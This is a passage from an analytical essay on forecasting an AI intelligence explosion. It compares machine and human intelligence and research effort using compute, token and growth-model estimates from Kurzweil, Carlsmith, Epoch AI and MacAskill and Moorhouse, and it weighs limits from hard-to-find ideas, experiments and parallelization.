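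The comparison is about the number of workers, and more workers don't always mean faster progress. While the number of American researchers grew 100-fold, growth in output per head stayed close to the 1.7% a year that Roodman reports as the average since 1820. The extra researchers may have been needed just to maintain that growth as discoveries became harder. A 100-fold increase within two years would test whether growth also stays steady when the workforce grows faster than discoveries become harder. This can't be settled from the human record, because no human workforce has ever grown so fast.

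Evans and colleagues themselves supply some evidence for a break. They note that an AI agent can copy itself, give each copy part of a problem, and combine the results. Villages and bureaucracies can divide up work too, but they have to recruit and train people, while an agent only needs more chips.

Improvements can also follow one another more quickly. Ord calls the time needed for one turn of the feedback loop its generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. A successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades to design. A better method for the main stage of training takes months, and an agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements soon because they leave the model unchanged, so a generation time of seconds doesn't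 describe AI development as a whole. Culture has fast loops too, since a good idea can spread in a week, but it can't produce a new generation of thinkers in three months.

### Tests a forecaster can apply

The two sides could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether to call the result a new event. It is more useful to ask how far a particular case departs from the older pattern, and a forecaster can check this in three ways:

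1. Generation time. How long does it take to get from one version of the system to the successor it helps to build?
2. Machine share. How much of the work of improving the system do machines do?
3. Departure from trend. Has some named quantity grown faster than its earlier record would lead us to expect?

Machine share is better defined as the fraction of the work that machines finish without a person directing each step than as the amount of progress that would disappear without machines. Tyler is right that nobody could design a modern processor without computers, but nobody could design one without engineers either, so the second definition would give both a share of 100%. Even under the first definition, the result depends on the unit of work counted. Anthropic's models write most of the company's new code, yet in August they completed only about a quarter of its research and development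 with just high-level supervision.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that the machine's contribution might set AI apart. Better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, so a feedback loop is not new. AI would differ by taking over a growing share of the tasks, so that each software advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next one.

The table applies the tests to five cases. The entries for generation time and machine share are rough judgements.

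| Case | Generation time | Machine share | Departure from trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Centuries | None | No separate jump in Hanson's model |
| Printing press | Decades | Almost none | None in productivity for two centuries |
| Internet | Years | Small | No clear jump in productivity |
| AI researcher with an AI assistant | Months | Partial and rising | Needs measuring |
| Fully automated AI laboratory | Months or less | All | Likely, but not certain |

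Writing must be among the most important inventions in history, yet it has no growth period of its own in Hanson's model, which describes nearly seven thousand years as a gradual shift from the farming growth rate to the industrial one. The population estimates for that era are too coarse to rule out a smaller effect of writing on growth. People did use writing to improve writing, for instance by inventing alphabets and schools, but machines did none of that work, and each improvement depended on a new generation learning it.

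Whether the printing press shows up as a break in growth depends on what the forecaster measures. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that yearly gains in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Gutenberg was printing in Europe by the 1450s, so an economist watching productivity would have waited two centuries for the first of these changes, and even then couldn't have been sure that printing caused it. Someone counting books would have seen a break within decades. Printers used books to spread better printing methods, but people made all the improvements.

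The internet has a tighter feedback loop, because engineers use it to share the code that runs it. They can release a new version of a program within days, although major changes to the network take years. Software does some of the testing and distribution, but people have done most of the design. The last rise in Philippon's series came around 1930, long before the internet, and growth in output per head in the United States has stayed close to its old average. By these tests, the internet is a very successful example of the human augmentation Engelbart had in mind.

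An AI assistant is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what its user is working on. A chemist who uses one to design a catalyst may get far more done, but the assistant itself doesn't improve, so this is augmentation. If a researcher at an AI company uses one to improve the training of the next model, the assistant is helping to build its successor, which may be ready within months. This meets the broad definition of recursive self-improvement. But the researcher may still be the bottleneck, just as the user of a better text editor is still limited by how fast they can think. Further speedups in coding would then help less and less until AI also took over more of the decisions.

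The same distinction applies to automated laboratories. A laboratory in which robots run every chemistry experiment could discover materials quickly without improving its own robots or software, so its machine share in the work of improving itself would be zero. A fully automated AI laboratory would have short generations and a machine share of 100%, making it the clearest break with the past among the five cases. Progress might still stay on trend, because the growing difficulty of research could cancel out the gain. Forecasters who see full automation should therefore expect a speed-up but still check whether it has happened.

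### Choosing the baseline

Whether an acceleration counts as a departure from trend depends on which trend it is compared with. Roodman plots ten thousand years of world output with logarithmic scales on both axes, measuring time as the number of years left until 2050. The points fall close to a straight line, and the farming and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle undulations" along it. In his preferred fit, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, and the median year for output to reach infinity is 2047, so an enormous acceleration in the 2040s would follow the trend.

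Whether a growth rate counts as an explosion depends on the baseline. Over the last two centuries, growth per head in the United States has been so steady that economists can reasonably expect the world economy to settle at 2.5% a year or less. If it grew by 10% in 2040 instead, that would be at least four times the expected rate, and many people would call it an explosion. But a simplified version of Roodman's curve, which runs to infinity in 2047, gives a growth rate of about 26% for 2040, so 10% would fall far below that forecast.

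Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal prediction, and he thinks the economy could collapse as well as accelerate. If output does rise sharply, he considers AI the most plausible cause. His model also gives a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never explodes, which is better taken as a warning about the model than as a forecast. The simplified curve implies that the world economy would be growing about 6.5% a year by 2019, but actual growth since 2000 averaged about 3.7%.

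The shape of the baseline matters as well as its length. Most economists assume that productivity grows by a roughly constant percentage each year. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence, across countries and periods, that it grows by a constant amount instead. Suppose productivity stands at 100 after rising by 2 in the past year. After 35 more years, it would reach 200 under the percentage rule and 170 under the constant-amount rule. If it actually reached 200, growth would be on trend under the first rule but well above trend under the second.

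For a forecast about the next ten years, I would use a baseline of the last few decades for the economy and a shorter recent one for AI, because today's laws and institutions developed at roughly the pace of those years. The ten-thousand-year record is still a useful warning that steady growth may not last. Forecasters should fix the dates of any baseline in advance. If the pace of AI progress doubled every year for five years, it would end up 32 times as fast, but a forecaster who compared each year only with the one before would report a doubling every time and never a fivefold jump.

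## Measuring machine intelligence against total human intelligence

A baseline sets the period for a comparison, but a forecaster also needs a quantity to compare. The most ambitious choice is to compare the total intelligence of the world's machines with the total intelligence of its people. An influx definition needs some version of these totals. Forecasters can also use them to estimate the year in which machines will overtake humanity, though the answer depends heavily on what they count.

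### Kurzweil's comparison

The earliest well-known attempt is from 2005, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, dated the singularity by comparing "nonbiological" intelligence with that of the whole human species. The calculation has three steps:

1. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains do 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy hardware that does 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computation. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year's new hardware will add 10²⁶, about as much as everyone alive.
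3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. Each year's new hardware will then add 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of humanity.

Kurzweil placed the singularity at the third step, in 2045, because he thought that equality would not be a profound expansion of intelligence. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument by the forecasting group AI Impacts, questions that choice. The group says a billionfold lead might serve as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened, but it is unclear why equality would not already be disruptive. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares one year's production of hardware with the whole living population. This makes little difference in practice, because if production grows 2.5-fold a year and nothing wears out, the total stock is only about 1.7 times the latest year's output.

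Software is a bigger problem, because the calculation of the date has no term for it. Kurzweil accepted that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and expected people to get the software by working out how the brain functions.

### Raw computation

Forecasters can now repeat Kurzweil's division with figures for real chips. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the unit, so a chip that can do twice as many operations per second counts as two. The H100's top speed is 1,979 trillion low-precision arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The world total is therefore 16 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵, or about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP/s.

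*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) provides the most thorough estimate for the brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He gave the most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance, which suggested that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not suffice, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

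| FLOP/s per brain | Source of the figure | Brains' worth of AI chips, end of 2025 | Share of eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range | 3.2 billion | 40% |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 32 million | 0.4% |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | 3.2 million | 0.04% |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's plausible range | 320,000 | 0.004% |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith's unlikely extreme | 32 | Almost none |

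Within Carlsmith's plausible range alone, the estimate varies by a factor of 10,000, from the equivalent of two-fifths of humanity to the population of one city. The chip count is far more certain, since most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database span a factor of about two.

The dates vary less than the totals because the number of chips is growing so fast. A November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace continued from the end of 2025, AI chips would match eight billion brains about now on Carlsmith's lowest figure, in 2034 on Kurzweil's, and in 2036 on Carlsmith's highest. Kurzweil's hardware forecast for the early 2030s may be only slightly early. But the first date shows the method's weakness, since hardly anyone would say that AI systems now do as much thinking as everyone in the world combined.

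Carlsmith's numbers are estimates of how much computing power would be enough to match a brain with the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. He didn't claim that computing power alone would be equivalent to a brain. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, enough for 400 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, but nobody had a program that would let it do the general work of one brain.

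Chips also have to store and move data. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strength of every connection and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Memory and communication between chips matter for today's models too. When Epoch AI took them into account, it found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the same year that raw computation grew 2.6-fold.

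### Work output

A second method measures work and makes no comparison with the brain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, divides the number of tokens that OpenAI's models could produce in a day by the number that a person processes in a working day. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

Epoch AI estimated the supply of tokens in two ways, first from OpenAI's hardware and then from its usage. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. Allowing for chips in use reaching only a fraction of their top speed, that is enough for around 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, its main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. On the usage side, ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message,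 that is 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter more for other customers brings it to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and settled on a median of 19 trillion.

The human side is harder to measure because people don't think in tokens. At a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, a person would get through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could deploy about 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person for the same work. On software tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, it used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined these approaches and estimated a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

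Epoch AI counted capacity only on tasks that models could already do. Many jobs include some tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do however long it ran, so the 7 million are not replacements for 7 million employees.

Measured by raw computation, the same chips would match only about 100,000 people, assuming 10²⁵ operations a day and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain. Epoch AI describes the gap between the two estimates as 500-fold, but its own figures imply about 70-fold, or about 20-fold if each brain works eight hours a day instead of 24.

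Much of the disagreement arises because GPT-5 uses so little computation per token. Producing about eight tokens a second, the assumed speed of human thought, would take it only 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than the 10¹⁵ estimated for the brain. A GPT-5 token may represent less thinking than a human one. The brain may also spend much of its computation on seeing and moving, or 10¹⁵ may be more than thinking requires. Nobody knows how much each of these contributes to the gap, so neither method can be used to check the other.

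### Expert equivalents

Chan and colleagues applied the second method to AI research to reach their figure of at least millions of top researchers for a single developer. Their supplementary material starts from about 10¹³ tokens a day for OpenAI alone. On a test of AI research skills, models had produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by that average gives 20 million researchers. They allowed for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, and "at least millions" refers to the bottom of that range.

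This workforce is hypothetical, and the assumption that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's may well be wrong. Existing models wrote the 500,000 tokens in the time available, but a system might need a different number to do a top researcher's work. If an expert-level system had to work 100 times as long on each problem, the central figure would drop from 20 million to 200,000.

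Chan and colleagues followed Epoch AI's method, so their result doesn't independently support Epoch AI's figure of 7 million. A rough calculation in Milkweed's *Compute as People* is a slightly better check because it uses prices. It equates an hour of expert labour with about half an hour on an H100, for tasks that models already solve. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents, running day and night, would do the work of about 2.9 million people working eight-hour days. But Milkweed also relied on token counts from AI research tasks, so the two calculations could share an error.

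### From the world's chips to people

The same steps give an estimate for the whole world at the end of 2025:

1. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running.
2. Suppose half of them ran finished models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research. That leaves 8 million.
3. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens from 480,000 H100-equivalents work out at about 40 million tokens each per day. At that rate, 8 million would produce about 320 trillion.
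4. Suppose a human working day is worth 2.5 million tokens, roughly the middle of the range from METR's tasks. The world's AI chips could then do the work of about 130 million people.

Steps 3 and 4 are the weakest. The number of tokens per chip depends on the size of the model, which Epoch AI had to guess, and on how fully the chips are used, which it put at 5% to 30%. The number of tokens in a human working day depends on the task and may have no single correct value. The table shows results across Epoch AI's ranges for both numbers.

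| Tokens per human working day | 21 million tokens per chip per day | 40 million | 210 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (speed of thought) | 690 million people | 1.3 billion | 6.9 billion |
| 2.5 million (middle of the software tasks) | 67 million | 130 million | 670 million |
| 8 million (top of the software tasks) | 21 million | 40 million | 210 million |

The result ranges from 21 million to 6.9 billion people, a factor of about 330. Machines add about a quarter of one percent to the world's population at the low end and nearly double it at the high end. Changing the share of chips in step 2 could at most double the total. Every entry also assumes that all these chips run a model like GPT-5, but many are used for other things, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

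*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, gives a much smaller estimate of 6.8 million AI workers for the whole world in early 2026, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone. It assumes 57.6 million tokens per worker each month, or about 2.9 million per working day. That is close to the middle row of the table, so the assumed number of tokens per worker explains little of the difference. But one of the post's three methods estimates how many AI workers the industry's $90 billion in annual revenue could pay for. This measures the work customers buy, which can be far less than the work chips could do.

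Human intelligence can also be measured by capacity or by finished work. Kurzweil called the 10²⁶ calculations per second of human brains "poorly utilized", since people sleep, daydream and watch television. A fair comparison uses the same measure for humans and machines. It also needs a date, because a September 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, so a conversion rate based on GPT-5 is soon out of date.

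### Whether intelligence adds up

Better data would narrow these ranges, but it wouldn't show that the total is meaningful. Adding up individual abilities makes sense for a task like translating a thousand letters, which a thousand translators can divide among themselves, but not for finding a proof that only one living mathematician could find.

Many attempts can sometimes make up for the low quality of each one. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% with 1,000 independent attempts and over 99% with 5,000. The extra attempts only help if someone can recognise the right answer, which is easy when the answer is a program that has to pass a test and hard when it is a theory of history. Running more copies of a model also doesn't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. Copies of the same model tend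 to fail in the same way, so their attempts are less independent than those of the same number of people.

AI abilities are also very uneven. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, but they also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. The same chips could therefore match millions of people on one task and not even one person on another. To average results across tasks, a forecaster would have to decide how much each task matters, and there is no neutral way to do that. Weighting tasks by wages would give a different total from weighting them by hours, and both would leave out work that no person can do.

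Even among tasks that AI does well, the same total can describe very different workforces. Seven million AI workers at human speed produce as many tokens per day as 70,000 at a hundred times human speed. The two workforces are interchangeable for answering customers' letters. But if a project has a hundred steps that must be done in order, and each takes a person a day, one fast worker could finish it in a day, while the larger workforce would need a hundred days. Epoch AI acknowledges that its count leaves out speed. Kurzweil argued that machines would be more powerful than people even at equal capacity, because they share skills, remember accurately and always run at their peak. AI Impacts replies that having some advantages doesn't show that machines have the advantage overall.

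### A total for one task

These objections are much weaker against a total for one specific task. If the task is fixing bugs that take a programmer an hour, all the units are alike, and anyone can check whether a fix works. GPT-5 would use 100,000 to 1 million tokens on each bug, at a cost of $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the programmer. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough for 19 to 190 million attempts, which is a day's work for 2.4 to 24 million programmers. If half the attempts fail, the equivalent number of programmers is also halved.

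The calculation should also include the people who check the work. Checking 19 million attempts at ten minutes each would take about 400,000 people a full working day. A count that leaves out the checkers overstates what the machines do alone, and a company without enough checkers would never reach the total. This limit mostly disappears where a computer can do the checking, as it often can for code.

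"Machines will be more intelligent than humanity by 2035" is not a usable forecast, but a narrower version can be. A forecaster might ask whether, in 2028, AI systems will translate more commercial documents than all human translators combined, to the standard that clients accept from people today. This question specifies the task, the standard and the date, and the measure is finished work instead of chips or tokens. The answer would be little help in forecasting an intelligence explosion, though, because translating documents doesn't produce better AI systems. To forecast an explosion, a forecaster would need to count research, above all research on AI.

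## Comparing AI research effort with human research effort

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, defines AI research effort as the amount of thinking that all running AI systems contribute to research at a given time. It measures this effort in equivalent remote human researchers. AI research effort is one million if the world would need a million extra people, working from their computers, to make the same contribution. AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would.

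This only works if "the same contribution" refers to the progress of research as a whole, not the labour people would have needed to copy a particular result. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows the difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 300 billion hours of research to match what AlphaFold did in one year. At 2,000 hours per researcher, that is a year's work for 150 million people, or fifteen times the world's roughly ten million researchers. But nobody would have paid that many people to find those structures, and science as a whole didn't progress sixteen times as fast that year.

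AI's contribution could also reach parity and then stop growing. Suppose coding takes up half of every researcher's time, and AI takes it over completely. Researchers then finish twice as much, as if their number had doubled, so AI has reached parity. Ten times as many AI coders would add nothing, because people still do the other half of the work at the old speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe parity as the point at which AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires. Their forecast for the years after parity depends on this much stronger condition.

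### The 25-fold growth figure

MacAskill and Moorhouse get their figure of 25-fold growth a year by multiplying a 2.5-fold rise in the computing power available for running AI models by a tenfold gain in efficiency. They assume that AI systems devote a constant share of their work to research. They consider 25-fold a low estimate because developers could also use the gains to run smarter models. Including a threefold yearly gain from improvements made after the main stage of training would raise it to 75-fold.

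Newer data are consistent with the first input. MacAskill and Moorhouse started from the combined speed of Nvidia's chips, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. A cross-check using AI companies' revenue and chip prices gave 2.7-fold. Epoch AI now reports that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. For running AI agents, 2.5 may be too low, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives the 4.6-fold yearly rise in capacity mentioned in the last section.

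The tenfold efficiency gain is more doubtful because it is inferred from prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a model with a better score on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04. The price fell 500-fold, or roughly tenfold a year. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper and when competition cuts profit margins. Cheaper chips also explain part of the 2.5-fold growth in computing power, so multiplying the two figures counts their effect twice.

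Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) separated these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, since sellers of those can't charge much more than the cost of the chips. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, a decline of about threefold a year remained, which they attributed to better algorithms.

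A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* implies a similar number. According to the footnote, halving the cost of running a language model takes about four times as much effective training compute. Effective training compute was growing about tenfold a year, enough to cut running costs by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, each year. The same footnote cites a board-game experiment in which the same saving took much less additional training compute, but language models are the more relevant case.

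If efficiency triples each year, AI research effort grows about 8-fold a year based on raw computing power (2.6 × 3) and about 14-fold based on Epoch AI's figure for agents (4.6 × 3). These rates may be too low for abilities that AI has only just acquired. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving scores in the highest range on a graduate-level science test fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. But the cost of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. If research needs the best model, the number of copies the world can run may hardly grow.

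The assumption that the research share stays constant has already failed at one company. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Over that period, AI research effort at OpenAI may have grown far faster than 25-fold a year. Such a shift can bring parity closer, but it can't sustain growth afterwards because a share can't exceed 100%. If the share ended at 50%, for example, it started at 0.5% and can only double once more.

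The 4% figure for human research effort comes from an estimate that it grew 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. Future growth could well be slower, since world population is growing only about 1% a year. The exact figure matters little when AI research effort is growing many times over.

### Why 600 and 82 are both correct

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Their calculation gives 600, since AI's labour grows 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, while human labour grows 4%.

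The other method compares continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. The rate is ln 25 ≈ 3.22 for AI effort and ln 1.04 ≈ 0.039 for human effort, so AI effort is growing about 82 times as fast. AI effort doubles about every two and a half months, and human effort doubles every 17.7 years.

The two answers differ because percentage increases compound. Over a month, AI effort rises by 31% and human effort by 0.33%, a ratio of about 94. Over a year the ratio is 600, and over ten years it is about 200 trillion. The other answer, 82, is the same for any period.

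If AI and human research effort start out equal, at 100 units each, people add 4 units in the next year and AI adds 2,400, or 600 times as much. If AI instead starts at a thousandth of human effort and grows at the same rate, it rises from 0.1 units to 2.5 in a year, which is a smaller addition than the 4 units from people.

The choice of growth rate also affects how robust the argument looks. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that even if AI progress became 100 times slower, total research effort would still grow far faster than before. A hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, which supports their claim. A hundredth of the continuous rate is only about 3.3% a year, which is slower than the growth in human researchers. The continuous rate is the better guide to how much of a slowdown the forecast could survive, because dividing it by 100 makes each doubling take 100 times as long.

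### The approach to parity

If AI research effort starts at one thousandth of human effort and grows 25-fold a year while human effort grows 4% a year, the ratio of AI to human effort rises 25 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 24-fold a year. AI effort then matches human effort after ln 1,000 ÷ ln 24 ≈ 2.2 years. Measured in units of human effort at parity, combined effort grows from 2 to 25 + 1.04 = 26.04 over the following year, or about 13-fold.

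If AI research effort grows fivefold a year, it matches human effort after 4.4 years, and a year later the combined effort is only three times what it was at parity. Fivefold growth is half the original pace, because it takes two years to produce the 25-fold rise that was originally assumed for one. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points and for the two growth rates that the 2026 data suggest.

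| Yearly growth in AI effort | Years to parity from 1/10 of human effort | From 1/1,000 | From 1/100,000 | Rise in combined effort in the year after parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.5 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 3-fold |
| 8-fold | 1.1 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 4.5-fold |
| 14-fold | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 7.5-fold |
| 25-fold | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 13-fold |

A forecaster who is wrong about the starting point by a factor of 100 misses the date by only 1.4 years if growth is 25-fold a year, and by 2.9 years if it is fivefold. This helps because nobody knows the starting point well. The last section's totals for the world's AI chips, which began at the equivalent of 21 million people, already exceed the number of human researchers. But those totals counted work on tasks that models could do, which may exclude much of research.

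Someone who watched only total research effort would have little warning that AI effort was about to match human effort. If AI effort grows 25-fold a year, the total rises by about 4% in the third year before parity, which is ordinary growth, then by 8% in the second, 100% in the last, and 1,200% in the year after parity.

The calculation assumes that AI workers can do the research, which having more copies doesn't guarantee. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. MacAskill and Moorhouse allowed for this problem by giving a much wider range than the table does. They thought parity was likely within two decades and possible within a few years.

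Money also limits how long the trend can last. MacAskill and Moorhouse put growth in the computation a dollar buys at about 1.35-fold a year, so 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power requires spending to rise about 1.85-fold a year. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. On trend, it would reach about $6 trillion in three years and about $470 trillion in ten, several times what the whole world economy now produces. AI research effort could reach parity with human research effort and its growth could slow soon after, unless AI made chips much cheaper or the economy much larger.

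### Turning effort into discovery

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that the decade after parity would bring a century's worth of technological progress, meaning what the world would achieve in 100 years if research effort kept growing at 4% a year. Fitting that much progress into a decade would take far more than ten times as many researchers.

The main reason is that ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the effective number of researchers had grown about 20-fold since 1930, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. Research productivity has also fallen in many separate industries and technologies, as *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) notes in summarising their work.

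Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate one another's results. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into one equation:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 represents duplicated work, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast. The exponent 2.4 represents new ideas becoming harder to find, so each time technology doubles, keeping the same pace takes about nine times as much effort. If effort grows 4% a year, technology growth settles at 1.25% a year.

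Research effort must rise 21.5-fold to make progress ten times as fast straight away, because 21.5^0.75 ≈ 10. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to keep growing at 40% a year instead of 4%. That adds another 29-fold increase over the decade, for a total of about 620-fold. AI would supply that increase in two years if its research effort grew 25-fold a year, and in a little over three years if it grew 8-fold a year.

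Even in the conservative scenario, where AI research effort grows fivefold a year, it multiplies about ten million times in ten years. The cost of chips does not by itself defeat the argument. If computing power stopped growing but efficiency still improved 2.5-fold a year, the rate assumed in that scenario, effort would rise about 9,500-fold over the same period.

But the growth has to continue after parity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. In models of this type, a fixed number of researchers can't keep technology growing exponentially, however good they are at the start, because ideas keep getting harder to find. A later section discusses whether AI's own research can sustain the efficiency gains.

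*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how advances in one field speed up research in others, and how higher economic output pays for more research. It finds that these two effects together can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. An estimate based on one field at a time would leave this out.

The exponent for duplicated work could be too high or too low. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that about half of the apparent effect comes from a decline in researchers' average ability, because the most able people tend to enter the profession first. AI copies wouldn't have that problem. But copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas, which should make duplication worse. The economist Phil Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than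 one Einstein and one Bohr.

### Physical experiments

So far the equation has included only the thinking part of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for laboratories, equipment and slow experiments would hold progress back. Drug trials in people, for example, take time no matter how much thinking researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse give three replies to this objection.

Overall progress depends on the average across fields, so it could be fast even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress, provided mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly enough. Researchers in the slower fields could also reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

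Second, if experiments were scarce and thinking was plentiful, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the best experiments and analysing their results. There would also be a strong incentive to build more laboratories, staffed at first by people working under AI scientists and later by robots.

The third reply is that developers can train AI systems for science, whereas evolution didn't shape human brains for it. One system could be expert in many fields at once, or work on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes.

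A note in the paper weakens the first reply. When a field becomes very productive, its share of the economy can shrink, so its fast progress counts for less in the average. Agriculture, the standard example, became enormously more productive and now makes up less than 1% of US output.

The second reply is stronger, but it depends on a large cut in experimental time. Take a ten-year project with seven years of thinking and three of experiments that must follow one another. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project still takes three years, which is 3.3 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, better design would also have to eliminate two-thirds of the experimental time. That seems achievable in some fields, but in others the experiments can't be shortened because cells, patients or materials change slowly.

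MacAskill and Moorhouse's own adjustment is more lenient. They weight thinking at 70% and physical inputs at 30%, based on the share of research spending that goes to labour. If physical inputs don't grow, a tenfold speed-up initially requires an 80-fold rise in thinking instead of a 21.5-fold rise. They allow for a 10,000-fold rise over the decade, and their conservative scenario supplies a thousand times that. But in their formula, extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories, and the ten-year project shows how that can fail.

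### Limits on parallel research

The standard equation has the same weakness even where no laboratory is involved. It implies that technology can advance at any speed if enough researchers work simultaneously. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times over.

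AI research has steps like this too. Parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts, and more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make any of them shorter. The researchers also have to choose different problems, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Trammell calls the tools that help them do this "parallelization technology" and gives the example of Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. At any moment, the existing tools limit how many researchers can be useful.

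What happens after automation then depends on how fast those tools improve:

- If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the standard forecast survives.
- If they improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than the number of researchers, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

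History is a poor guide to which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to organise them, so people have rarely run into the second limit. AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and records without years of training. He expects a large but finite increase in the number of researchers that can usefully work together when AI systems replace people.

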